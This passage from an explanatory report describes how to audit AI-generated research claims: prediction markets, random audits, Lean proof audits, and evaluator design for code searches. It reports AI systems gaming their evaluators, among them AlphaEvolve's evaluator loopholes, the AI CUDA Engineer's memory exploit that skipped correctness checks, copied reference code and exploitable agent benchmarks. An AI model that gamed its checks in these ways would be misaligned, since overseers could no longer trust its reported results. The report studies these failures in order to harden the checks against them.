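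The trained system chose correctly for 77 percent of the pairs. On ideas about language processing, its accuracy was only 64.4 percent, still far better than that of a group of 25 human experts. Models without this training, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. A laboratory that asks a general chatbot to rank its ideas may therefore get a nearly random order, although o3 is now an old model.

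Follow-up work has tried to make such forecasts with smaller models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models with 8 billion parameters to predict which of two ideas will do better on a particular test. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that models also predict results better than experts in a laboratory science.

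These forecasts have two limits as a way of ranking discovery claims. The better of two ideas may still not be worth an expert's time. The training pairs also come from published papers, which leave out many failed ideas, while most AI-generated candidates may be ideas that would fail.

Groups of people can make forecasts too. In a prediction market on replication, traders buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if a repeat of a study confirms its finding. A price of 70 cents is then a 70 percent forecast, which can go directly into the priority formula. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four forecasting projects covering 103 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. The markets predicted 73 percent of the replication results correctly. Average answers to a simple survey correlated with the results almost as strongly as market prices did, so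 a laboratory could start by asking a few experts for their probabilities.

A market also needs somebody to run the test eventually, or the contracts never pay out. For a large batch of AI claims, the organiser could open a market on each one, test a random tenth and refund the bets on the rest. Traders would have a reason to forecast every claim carefully because any claim might be tested. But reading the claims takes expert time, so this approach makes sense mainly when each test is expensive.

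### Why top-ranked claims disappoint

The top claims in a noisy ranking are usually overrated, even if the judge is fair. Suppose 900 claims are mediocre, with a true worth of 5 out of 10, and 90 are good, with a true worth of 7. The judge's score is equally likely to be 2 points too low, right or 2 points too high.

The 30 claims that score 9 are all good claims whose scores are too high by chance, so their true worth is 7. Another 330 claims score 7, but 300 of these are mediocre claims whose scores are too high by chance, and only 30 are good claims with accurate scores. The average worth of the 330 is about 5.2. The ranking still helps, since the claims with the highest scores are the best, but anyone who takes the scores literally will overestimate these claims.

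Because luck can inflate high scores, they should be moved towards the average by an amount based on past results. If claims that scored 9 have turned out to be worth 7, the formula should use 7. The correction should be larger for claims with only one or two comparisons, because luck affects their scores more. Getting several independent judgements of each leading claim also reduces the effect of luck.

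Collecting more judgements does not correct a bias that the judges share. The AI ideas that Si and colleagues tested had already been selected. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 seed ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Luck in that tournament cannot easily explain the later fall in scores, because human experts had scored the winners afresh. It seems more likely that some features, such as an ambitious plan, raised both the model's rankings and the experts' scores.

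Fluent writing can also impress both. *AI for Auto-Research* warns that polished manuscripts can hide unsupported claims and that automated reviews can be lenient or open to manipulation. Ding and colleagues recount that the developers of ChemCrow, an AI assistant for chemists, found that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish its own correct results from its flawed ones. Rewriting every claim in the same short format before comparing them would remove some of the advantage of good prose, though the rewriting could introduce errors.

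Conversely, AI judges can underrate unusual work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that AI-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. Such a judge gives a claim little credit for originality but counts every doubtful step against it. Telling the judge to reward originality may not solve the problem. Google DeepMind reports a similar trade-off in systems that generate ideas. These systems make more mistakes when tuned for originality and drift towards what is already known when tuned for caution.

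### Random audits and reserved places

A ranking, like a screen, needs random checks of the claims that experts would otherwise skip. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes three levels of review: automated checks, human inspection of a random sample and anything flagged as suspicious, and full expert review of high-stakes claims.

Suppose a laboratory receives 400 claims a month and its experts can examine 40. They could take 30 from the top of the ranking, 5 at random from the other 370, and 5 from a list of unusual claims. After ten months, they might find that 60 of the 300 top-ranked claims were valid (20 percent), but only 2 of the 50 random ones (4 percent). That difference would show that the ranking was working. If the two rates were about the same, the ranking would be no better than choosing claims at random.

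The same audit suggests that the ranking misses about 150 valid results, which is 4 percent of the 3,700 lower-ranked claims, although with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to about 500. A random review has a 4 percent chance of finding a valid claim, compared with 20 percent for a review chosen by rank, so if the laboratory makes five of its reviews each month random, it will find only about 0.8 fewer valid results on average.

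Random audits also provide better data for training a forecasting model. Si and colleagues suggest training such models on the outcomes of past projects. If those outcomes came only from top-ranked claims, the model would learn little about the kinds of claims that the old ranking tended to place too low.

The places reserved for unusual claims need a different selection rule, or they will go to the next five claims in the ranking. One option is to choose claims that judges strongly disagree about, since an average score hides that one expert thought a claim was excellent. Another is to let each expert pick one claim a month without having to persuade anyone else. A famous claim that is unlikely to be true can also take one of these places, preferably if there is a quick first test for it.

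*The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes a scheme that combines prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide which claims to verify first. The scheme then assigns each claim a status based on how thoroughly people have checked it, with explicit conditions for moving from one status to another.

The three signals need different handling. A market price is an estimate of probability, so it can go directly into the priority formula. A statistical threshold sets a minimum standard of evidence, but a system that tests thousands of patterns will get some past any fixed threshold by chance, so the threshold should get stricter as the number of patterns tested grows. An anomaly could be an error or the most interesting result in the batch, so it should lead experts to examine the claim sooner and should not lower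 the claim's rating.

A public list should show each claim's status label, so that readers don't assume a claim ranked 300th is wrong when it is only unchecked. Other researchers can also use the label to judge how far to rely on the claim. If someone starts to build on it, a mistake would do more harm, so the claim should move up the queue.

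## Checking mathematical proofs

A computer can check a formal version of a mathematical proof, or experts can read the argument. A computer checks each step far more strictly, but someone still has to make sure that the theorem it checked is the one that was announced.

### How Lean works

In Lean, a theorem and its proof are both pieces of code. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof and accepts it only if every step follows the rules.

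Authors rarely write all these steps themselves. They give short commands and larger programs fill in the details, or an AI system writes the whole proof. The kernel checks whatever these tools produce, so bugs in them may prevent a proof from being found but can't get a wrong one accepted.

A reader therefore has to trust only the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement. The axioms are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. The three standard ones are that two statements are equal if they imply each other, that an item can be picked from any non-empty collection, and that equivalent items become equal once they are grouped together. Few mathematicians would object to any of them. The formal statement, including every definition it relies on, usually needs the most care, because the kernel cannot check whether it matches the problem the author meant to solve.

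### Auditing a formal proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Outsiders audited it within about a day, using a method that works equally well for a ten-line proof.

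The auditor first compiles a clean copy of the code using official versions of Lean and of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics. The auditor should do this on an isolated machine, because Lean files can run other programs while they compile.

In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in its lemmas. An extra axiom might assume the result. The list also shows any use of "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts, with a warning, where a proof is missing. Searching the files for that word then finds the gap.

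The auditor also runs the proof through kernels written by other people, in case Lean's own has a bug. Finally, someone writes a short "challenge file" that contains the theorem and imports only Mathlib, as Rute (2025) recommended on the Lean community's forum. The program Comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that theorem. An expert can then read one short file instead of searching a huge library for definitions that might have been altered.

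The table combines results from Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certified the proof on 21 November.

| Check | What it can catch | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Compile a clean copy | Broken steps, missing files, an altered library | All 175,187 modules compiled; 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones |
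| List the axioms | Hidden assumptions and unproved placeholders | Only the three standard axioms |
| Run other kernels | Bugs in Lean's own kernel | Several accepted the proof, one in under 28 minutes |
| Compare with a challenge file | A theorem that only looks like the announced one | Two programs found an exact match |
| Read the statement and its definitions | A formal statement that differs from the original problem | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version |

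Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped to find the proof. The result does not depend on his audit alone, because dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The kernels checked that export, which is inert data, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

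Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* argues that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs. That is a fair assessment of the risk of errors in the proof's steps, but no kernel would detect a mistake in how the theorem was formally stated.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Fermat's Last Theorem takes only one sentence to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. The theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of 3 or more.

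Someone formalising Fermat's Last Theorem could put *n* in the wrong place and write that for all positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* there is some *n* of 3 or more for which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* differs from *cⁿ*. The prover can then choose *n* after seeing the other three numbers. If *c* is no bigger than the larger of *a* and *b*, the left side always exceeds the right, so any *n* will do. If *c* is bigger than both, *cⁿ* eventually outgrows the sum, so a large enough *n* will do. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but the statement it proves is much weaker than Fermat's Last Theorem.

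A theorem's conditions can contradict each other too. If the file required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the theorem would be true whatever its conclusion, because no such number exists. Lean's definitions can also differ from the usual ones. Its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, which can change the meaning of an ordinary-looking formula.

A good defence is to test the statement before looking at the proof. The auditor can look for an example that satisfies all the theorem's conditions, prove a few facts that should follow from each definition, and try to prove the theorem with a trivial argument.

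In January 2026, members of the Lean forum checked a public formalisation of the Navier–Stokes problem. Their discussion, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), began with a question about David Budden, who had claimed to have a Lean proof. Tomas Skrivan looked up the formal statement that Budden was reportedly using and saw that it was badly broken.

The statement offered two alternatives. The first was that smooth solutions last for ever, which the file expressed as an infinite end time. But the file also defined the end time as an ordinary number, so no solution could qualify. The second was that some solution breaks down, meaning that nothing continues it past a certain time. But the file let the prover choose the region of space where the equations had to hold. An empty region has no points where the equations could fail, so choosing one allowed every solution to continue.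 Another member, Mirek Olšák, wrote short proofs that no solution lasts for ever and that none breaks down. He posted them as his "full end-to-end" solution and joked that people should invest in his AI company.

On the same forum, Morrison (2025) had already objected to the quantifiers in an earlier version. The theorem took the starting flow as an input and stated that this flow either stays smooth or breaks down. With sensible definitions, one of those must be true of any single flow, so we would learn nothing from a proof. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* avoids this by formalising each possible answer as a separate theorem.

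Jason Rute, who also took part in the January discussion, was not very worried about the famous problems, because the community would quickly scrutinise any proposed solution. He worried more about lesser theorems that nobody would look at so closely. Most AI-generated proofs are of such theorems, including nearly all of those in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Proving any one of four statements would settle the Clay Mathematics Institute's problem. Statements A and B are that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, with no outside force on it, stays smooth forever. A concerns unlimited space, and B concerns a space that repeats at regular intervals. Statements C and D are that a smooth flow can break down in those two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force.

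OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its agents had proved C and D. In their construction, a fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and accelerating until its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The fluid's total energy stays finite because the fast-moving core keeps shrinking. Keeping the force smooth throughout is difficult because the terms that describe the fluid's acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous, so they must cancel almost exactly.

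The agents reached the proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. The manuscript has 166 pages. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) uses OpenAI's public prices to estimate that the computing for this problem would have cost $6 million to $10 million.

According to OpenAI, the formal theorem for C is that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. An auditor should check that the proof rules out every such solution, because even if one flow breaks down, a different, smooth flow might satisfy the same equations from the same starting data.

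#### Who has checked it

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code compiled and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, whose team has criticised the formalisation, also thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

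That is good evidence, but there is less public evidence than for the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities do not seem to have issued a similar certificate for this proof. An outsider could produce a certificate, because OpenAI's repository includes instructions for running Comparator and Google DeepMind's versions of C and D provide an independent statement to compare with. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) promised updates on the prize review, but the institute does not seem to have announced a decision by late November.

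#### The paper and the code contain different proofs

Confidence in the Lean proof does not extend to the 166-page paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared parts of that paper with the Lean code and found that they differ.

A valid Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the original argument for it was correct. In one example, GPT-6 Astra was asked to write a Lean version of a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. An AI system that keeps revising until Lean accepts its code may well replace a broken argument with one that works.

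In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma limits how sharply the solution of a certain equation can vary. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper requires *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, whereas the closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5 and is therefore weaker. Both proofs sum a quantity over a two-dimensional grid. This quantity shrinks as the inverse third power of distance in the paper and the inverse fourth power in the code. Any power above 2 makes such a sum finite, so this difference does not indicate an error in the paper. However, nobody can cite the paper's stronger bound as computer-checked.

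The paper and the code also differ in the part that rules out a second solution, where they prove different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

The team also argues that no program can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no computer can do this in general. The result is about all possible texts, so someone could still translate a particular paper correctly. Lean can verify the theorem, but the paper still needs the same reading as any other.

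#### A stronger claim

The September proof left open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that nobody outside the team had checked the result. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so a full check was impossible. Headlines from that week about an "unchecked Navier–Stokes proof" refer to this paper, not OpenAI's.

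### Reading a proof that nobody has formalised

Most proofs still have no Lean version, so experts have to read them. They rarely read a proof from start to finish.

A better place to start is the key lemma, the step that overcomes the obstacle earlier attempts could not. In the Vlasov–Maxwell manuscript described earlier, this lemma is the claim that a particle's momentum *P* takes at least *c*/log *P* to double. If the true minimum were *c*/(log *P*)², the times for successive doublings could shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9, whose sum is finite, so the momentum could become infinite in a finite time. The theorem depends on that power of log *P*, so a reader who has only a day should use it to check this lemma.

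The next step is to try special cases where the answer is known. At *x* = 0 the expression in the Astra example equals 1, but the wrong factorisation gives −1, so a reader can find the mistake in seconds. The same check works on harder problems. Mathematicians proved decades ago that smooth flows in two dimensions stay smooth, so an argument that they can break down in three must be wrong if it would work just as well in two. If the argument is sound, its author should be able to point to the step that needs the third dimension.

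Long proofs often need several specialists to check them. When Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, the journal divided it among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, kept asking about a step in his section until Wiles realised that it did not work. Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year to find a way round it.

When specialists each check a different part of a proof, they can miss mismatches between the parts. One specialist may confirm that a lemma holds for smooth functions while another assumes that it holds for rougher ones. Each reader should therefore write down exactly what their part assumes and proves, and one person should check that these lists fit together. Automated reviewers can suggest where to look for errors. A reading that finds none is still weaker evidence than a successful Lean audit, because readers tire and skip steps that look familiar.

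### What formalisation costs

Formalisation was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, reports that the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that it took 40 hours for each textbook page. Thakker claims that OpenAI's 17 hours amount to a 10,000-fold fall in cost.

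The published numbers do not support that. At 40 hours a page, 166 pages would take 6,640 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, which is about 400 times as long as 17 hours. A research paper is denser than a textbook, which would increase the gap, but the 40 hours are a person's working time and the 17 hours are elapsed time on an unknown number of computers. The fall is certainly large, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how large it is in money.

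The human share of the work has fallen less, because someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. This took little effort for the Riemann hypothesis, since Mathlib already contained all the definitions, but it takes much more in fields where the library lacks them. In May 2026, Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* still listed two problems whose formal statements were incomplete: the Hodge conjecture, about the geometry of shapes defined by polynomial equations, and the Yang–Mills problem, about the mathematical basis of particle physics. Nobody could therefore submit a valid proof of either to that collection.

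OpenAI has since announced a proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to show that the theory is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists had to compare about a million lines of Lean with the problem, and said on 10 November that it was satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. If a field has no agreed formal definitions, the proof's author has to write them, and a mistake in them can make the theorem meaningless without causing an error message. A developer planning to formalise results in such a field should get experts to review the definitions before spending money on the proofs.

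### Is a correct proof a finished discovery?

For most of the history of mathematics, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so convincing them meant explaining the result to them. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* points out that Lean, a program that checks proofs, makes it possible to convince people without explaining the result. Mathematicians disagree about whether a proof that passes the check but explains nothing to anyone is enough.

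One argument for making correctness the standard is that understanding is an unreliable test of truth. Experts have followed and accepted wrong proofs. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said of the Riemann proof that a computer is "way pickier than I am", according to Hindustan Times. A correct theorem is also useful immediately, even if no one can explain its proof. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof makes them all secure. James Maynard, a number theorist at the University of Oxford, has said he is 98 or 99 percent certain that Alpöge's proof is right.

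But Maynard also thinks a correct answer is only part of the goal. He told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and that solving the problem had always been about the understanding behind it. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't indicate which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas connect. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting, but that for now it "doesn't teach us much". Buckmaster expects real insight into the equations to provide new tools for studying fluids, and perhaps better models of turbulence, but a proof that breakdown can happen doesn't provide these by itself.

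Terence Tao adds that people learn from the effort of solving a problem, and he compared having AI do it to sending machines to the gym to lift your weights (The New York Times, *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*, 2026). His argument is about how mathematicians should learn, so it would apply even to a beautifully written AI paper. The readability problem is easier to fix. The Harvard CMSA summit in October recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, which would allow a result to have both a formal certificate and an explanation.

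How much the missing explanation matters depends on why people wanted the answer. Many results already assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a large part of a proof's value comes from certifying that it is correct. But mathematicians had also hoped that a proof would reveal new connections between fields, and Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude worked out. Engineers were already using the Navier–Stokes equations and will go on doing so. Most of the value of that result lies in how the breakdown happens, which mathematicians have barely begun to extract from the proof. The Yang–Mills result is similar, because physicists already trusted the theory. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. The committee that approved the Lean code said "we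 do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

A claim record can list "proved" and "explained" separately. The first entry should link to the audit, and the second should name a person who can present the argument and answer questions about it. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a good question would be which step fails in two dimensions.

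## Testing algorithms, code and engineering designs

A program can score well in testing without doing what people want, even though claims about algorithms and code look easier to check than almost any others because anyone with the program can run it. The evaluator that scores a program measures only a proxy, a quantity that is easy to compute and usually rises with what people want. Suppose a delivery company wants faster route planning, and its evaluator times each candidate program on 1,000 saved journeys. A program that stores the 1,000 answers and looks them up would score very well but fail on a new journey.

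Someone who writes ten programs by hand is unlikely to exploit a flaw in the scoring by accident, but an automated search tries thousands of programs and keeps those that score best. If one candidate in 2,000 exploits a flaw, ten candidates have about a 0.5 percent chance of including one that does, while 10,000 candidates will include about five. Those five will probably get the top scores, so the search will build its next candidates from them. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without any intention to deceive.

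### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known search of this kind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Suppose the user wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. The evaluator runs each program, counts the links in the network it builds and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden loop. AlphaEvolve then repeats three steps:

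1. **Propose.** It takes a program from its database, adds other programs and their scores as inspiration, and asks a language model for edits.
2. **Score.** It runs the edited program through the evaluator, often starting with quick tests so that bad candidates drop out early.
3. **Select.** It stores promising programs in the database, where better ones are more likely to become the basis for later edits.

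Small details of the evaluator can determine whether an invalid design scores best. For example, if the penalty for a forbidden loop is too low, a network with such a loop can outscore every network that follows the rules.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. These answers are often easier to check than to find. For example, AlphaEvolve can write programs that search for a good network, rather than build one directly. These programs may be hard to understand, but a checker needs to examine only the final network.

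### A result that a computer can check exactly

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) normally takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

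Each of the 48 steps multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Every entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the 48 products. For step *t*, let *u*ₜ(*a*) be the weight on entry *a* of the first matrix, *v*ₜ(*b*) the weight on entry *b* of the second, and *w*ₜ(*c*) the weight that the step's product has in entry *c* of the answer. The method is correct if every choice of *a*, *b* and *c* satisfies

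*u*₁(*a*)*v*₁(*b*)*w*₁(*c*) + … + *u*₄₈(*a*)*v*₄₈(*b*)*w*₄₈(*c*) = 1 or 0

The total must be 1 when the ordinary formula for entry *c* includes the product of *a* and *b*, and 0 otherwise. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) give the general version of these equations in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*. Here there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check in moments. If they all hold, the method works for every pair of matrices, so there is no need to test it on sample inputs. The check needs exact arithmetic, because rounded weights can satisfy every equation to ten decimal places without being close to an exact solution.

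Novikov and colleagues published the method, so outsiders could examine it. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, converted it into a version that uses only fractions and included a short program that verifies the new version. The conversion is reversible and preserves correctness, so verifying the new version also verifies the original.

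The claim to be first has held up less well. Novikov and colleagues called the result the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting for 56 years. But Moran and colleagues and Dumas and colleagues both point out that Igor Kaporin had published a method for complex numbers with 48 multiplications in November 2024. Moran and colleagues proved that Kaporin's method cannot be converted into an equivalent one with real numbers. AlphaEvolve's can be, so the two methods are not equivalent. An earlier AI system had reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

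The new method also saves less time than readers might expect from the headline. The first program Dumas and colleagues wrote for it needs 48 multiplications and 315 additions and simple scalings, or 363 operations in total. The ordinary method needs 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112 operations. The new method saves time only when each entry is itself a large block of numbers, because multiplying blocks takes far more work than adding them. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, which split into five levels of blocks, it uses about 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

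Rounding errors matter too. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) found a version with smaller errors, but for large matrices it takes about 20 percent more operations than their fastest direct version. The count of 48 multiplications is mathematically correct, but a claim that the method is faster or better in practice would need separate tests.

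### Candidates that exploited the evaluator

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. The paper lists every problem the team tried, including the failures, so readers can work out how often the system succeeded.

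The team also saw what it called a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions. One cause was evaluators that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10π*x*) equals zero at each of those points, so it passes, but it is negative everywhere else.

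Checking more points would catch this function but not a faster wave. A safer test uses a limit on how steeply the function can rise or fall. If the points are 0.001 apart, every number between 0 and 1 is within 0.0005 of a checked point. If the slope also never exceeds 100 in either direction, the function can change by at most 0.05 over that distance. A value of at least 0.05 at every checked point then proves that the function is never negative between 0 and 1.

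A score that guides a search well may be a poor final test. In a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, AlphaEvolve did better with a score based on the distances between the cylinders than it would have with a count of contacts, because distances show whether a near miss is improving. But cylinders a billionth of a unit apart would score almost perfectly without touching, so the final check must prove that they touch.

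Some constructions had to work for infinitely many prime numbers, but an evaluator can test only some. In one three-dimensional case, another AI system, Deep Think, produced a proof and a formula for the construction's size. The team compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, then used a third system to translate the proof into Lean. The proof for the four-dimensional case was too hard for that third system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

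Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. The shorter estimate probably covers writing a first evaluator, while the longer one includes finding out what that evaluator left out.

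Flawed evaluators are also common outside mathematics. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five sets of tests for AI agents that work through a computer's command line. Leading models could exploit the evaluators of 323 tasks, or 16 percent, when given only the task description. This is worrying for contests that score software repairs automatically. A useful precaution would be to have an AI system attack the evaluator before the real search begins, repair the flaws it finds and repeat the process.

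### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Robert Tjarko Lange of Sakana and his co-authors described their collection of kernels as "verified".

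Other people soon ran the code. One X user reported that it made training three times slower, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle bug, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Sakana credited a reader called main_horse with showing that the system had found a way to "cheat", according to Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*.

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces a statement in which the company said that a memory exploit in the evaluation code had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and that the system had found other exploits too. Sakana apologised, said it had strengthened the evaluator and promised to revise its paper and results.

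Sakana's statement does not explain the exploit in detail, but *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common flaw of this type. An evaluator may run a trusted program, then the candidate, and compare their outputs. If the computer reuses the memory that held the trusted answer, that answer may still be there when the evaluator reads the candidate's output. A candidate that does nothing would then pass, and it would appear extremely fast because it finishes almost instantly. The evaluator can prevent this by filling the output memory with meaningless values before each run and keeping the trusted answer where the candidate cannot reach it.

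A candidate program can also compute the right answer without supporting the claim. The Stanford lab found models that called an existing library instead of writing a kernel, or wrote a kernel and never used it. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write kernels. It reports that models sometimes copied the reference program, and that the developers added strict rules to block this. So someone has to read the winning code as well as run it.

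A rough calculation can show that a claimed speed is impossible before anyone runs the code. Suppose a kernel adds two lists of numbers that take up 1 gigabyte each and writes a third list of the same size. It must move 3 gigabytes, so on a chip that moves 2,000 gigabytes a second it needs at least 1.5 milliseconds. If the existing kernel takes 3 milliseconds, a replacement on that chip can be at most twice as fast, so a claim that it is 100 times faster must be wrong.

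It also helps to ask what became faster. Import AI describes the claim as being about individual kernels, while Kowatek describes it as being about training whole models. If a kernel accounts for 5 percent of training time, making it 100 times faster cuts total training time by slightly less than 5 percent.

### A checking procedure

The checker should first have someone who hasn't seen the first evaluator's code write a second evaluator from the original problem description. If the two give different results for a candidate, at least one of them has a mistake. The search must not have access to the second evaluator, or it may learn to exploit that one too.

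Next, the checker runs the program on inputs that were not used to develop it, including awkward ones such as empty lists and unusual sizes. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this approach to study AI agents that optimise graphics kernels and other algorithms, holding back a set of realistic tasks from the agents. Passing such tests does not prove that a program is correct, since one that passes 300 random tests could plausibly fail on as many as 1 percent of similar inputs. For some claims, such as those about matrix multiplication, exact arithmetic can show whether the program is correct for every input.

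A claim of improvement also needs a fair baseline. An AI system may have tried thousands of versions of its own program while the old program still has its default settings, so the old program should get a similar amount of tuning on the same machine. One demanding set of software tests, described in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, requires an AI system's change to preserve correctness and achieve at least 95 percent of an expert's speed-up.

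When comparing search systems, it matters how much computing each one used. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source alternative to AlphaEvolve and reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. It also reports that, under matched budgets, the system beat two other open systems on 6 of 9 problems. The second comparison is better evidence about which search method works best, because differences in computing power could explain the first.

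To time two programs, the checker should run them alternately and many times, because chips slow down as they heat up and other software uses them at the same time. A graphics chip can still be working when the main program goes on to its next step, so the timer must wait for the chip to finish.

Hardware needs physical measurements as well. AlphaEvolve found a simpler circuit for one of Google's AI chips that does the same job as the original. If a circuit takes two 8-bit numbers, a computer can compare the old and new designs on all 65,536 possible inputs. With two 32-bit numbers, the same comparison would take almost 600 years at a billion inputs a second, so engineers need a formal proof that the circuits are equivalent. They still have to measure how much power the finished chip uses and how hot it gets, because the proof can't show either. For a design such as a heat sink, the checker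 should build several copies of the old and new versions, because manufactured parts vary. A technician should then measure them without knowing which is which.

### How a 20 percent gain shrinks

Suppose an AI system claims to have cut the running time of an image-processing routine from 100 to 80 milliseconds. It tried 1,000 candidates, timed each one once and reported the fastest. These numbers are invented.

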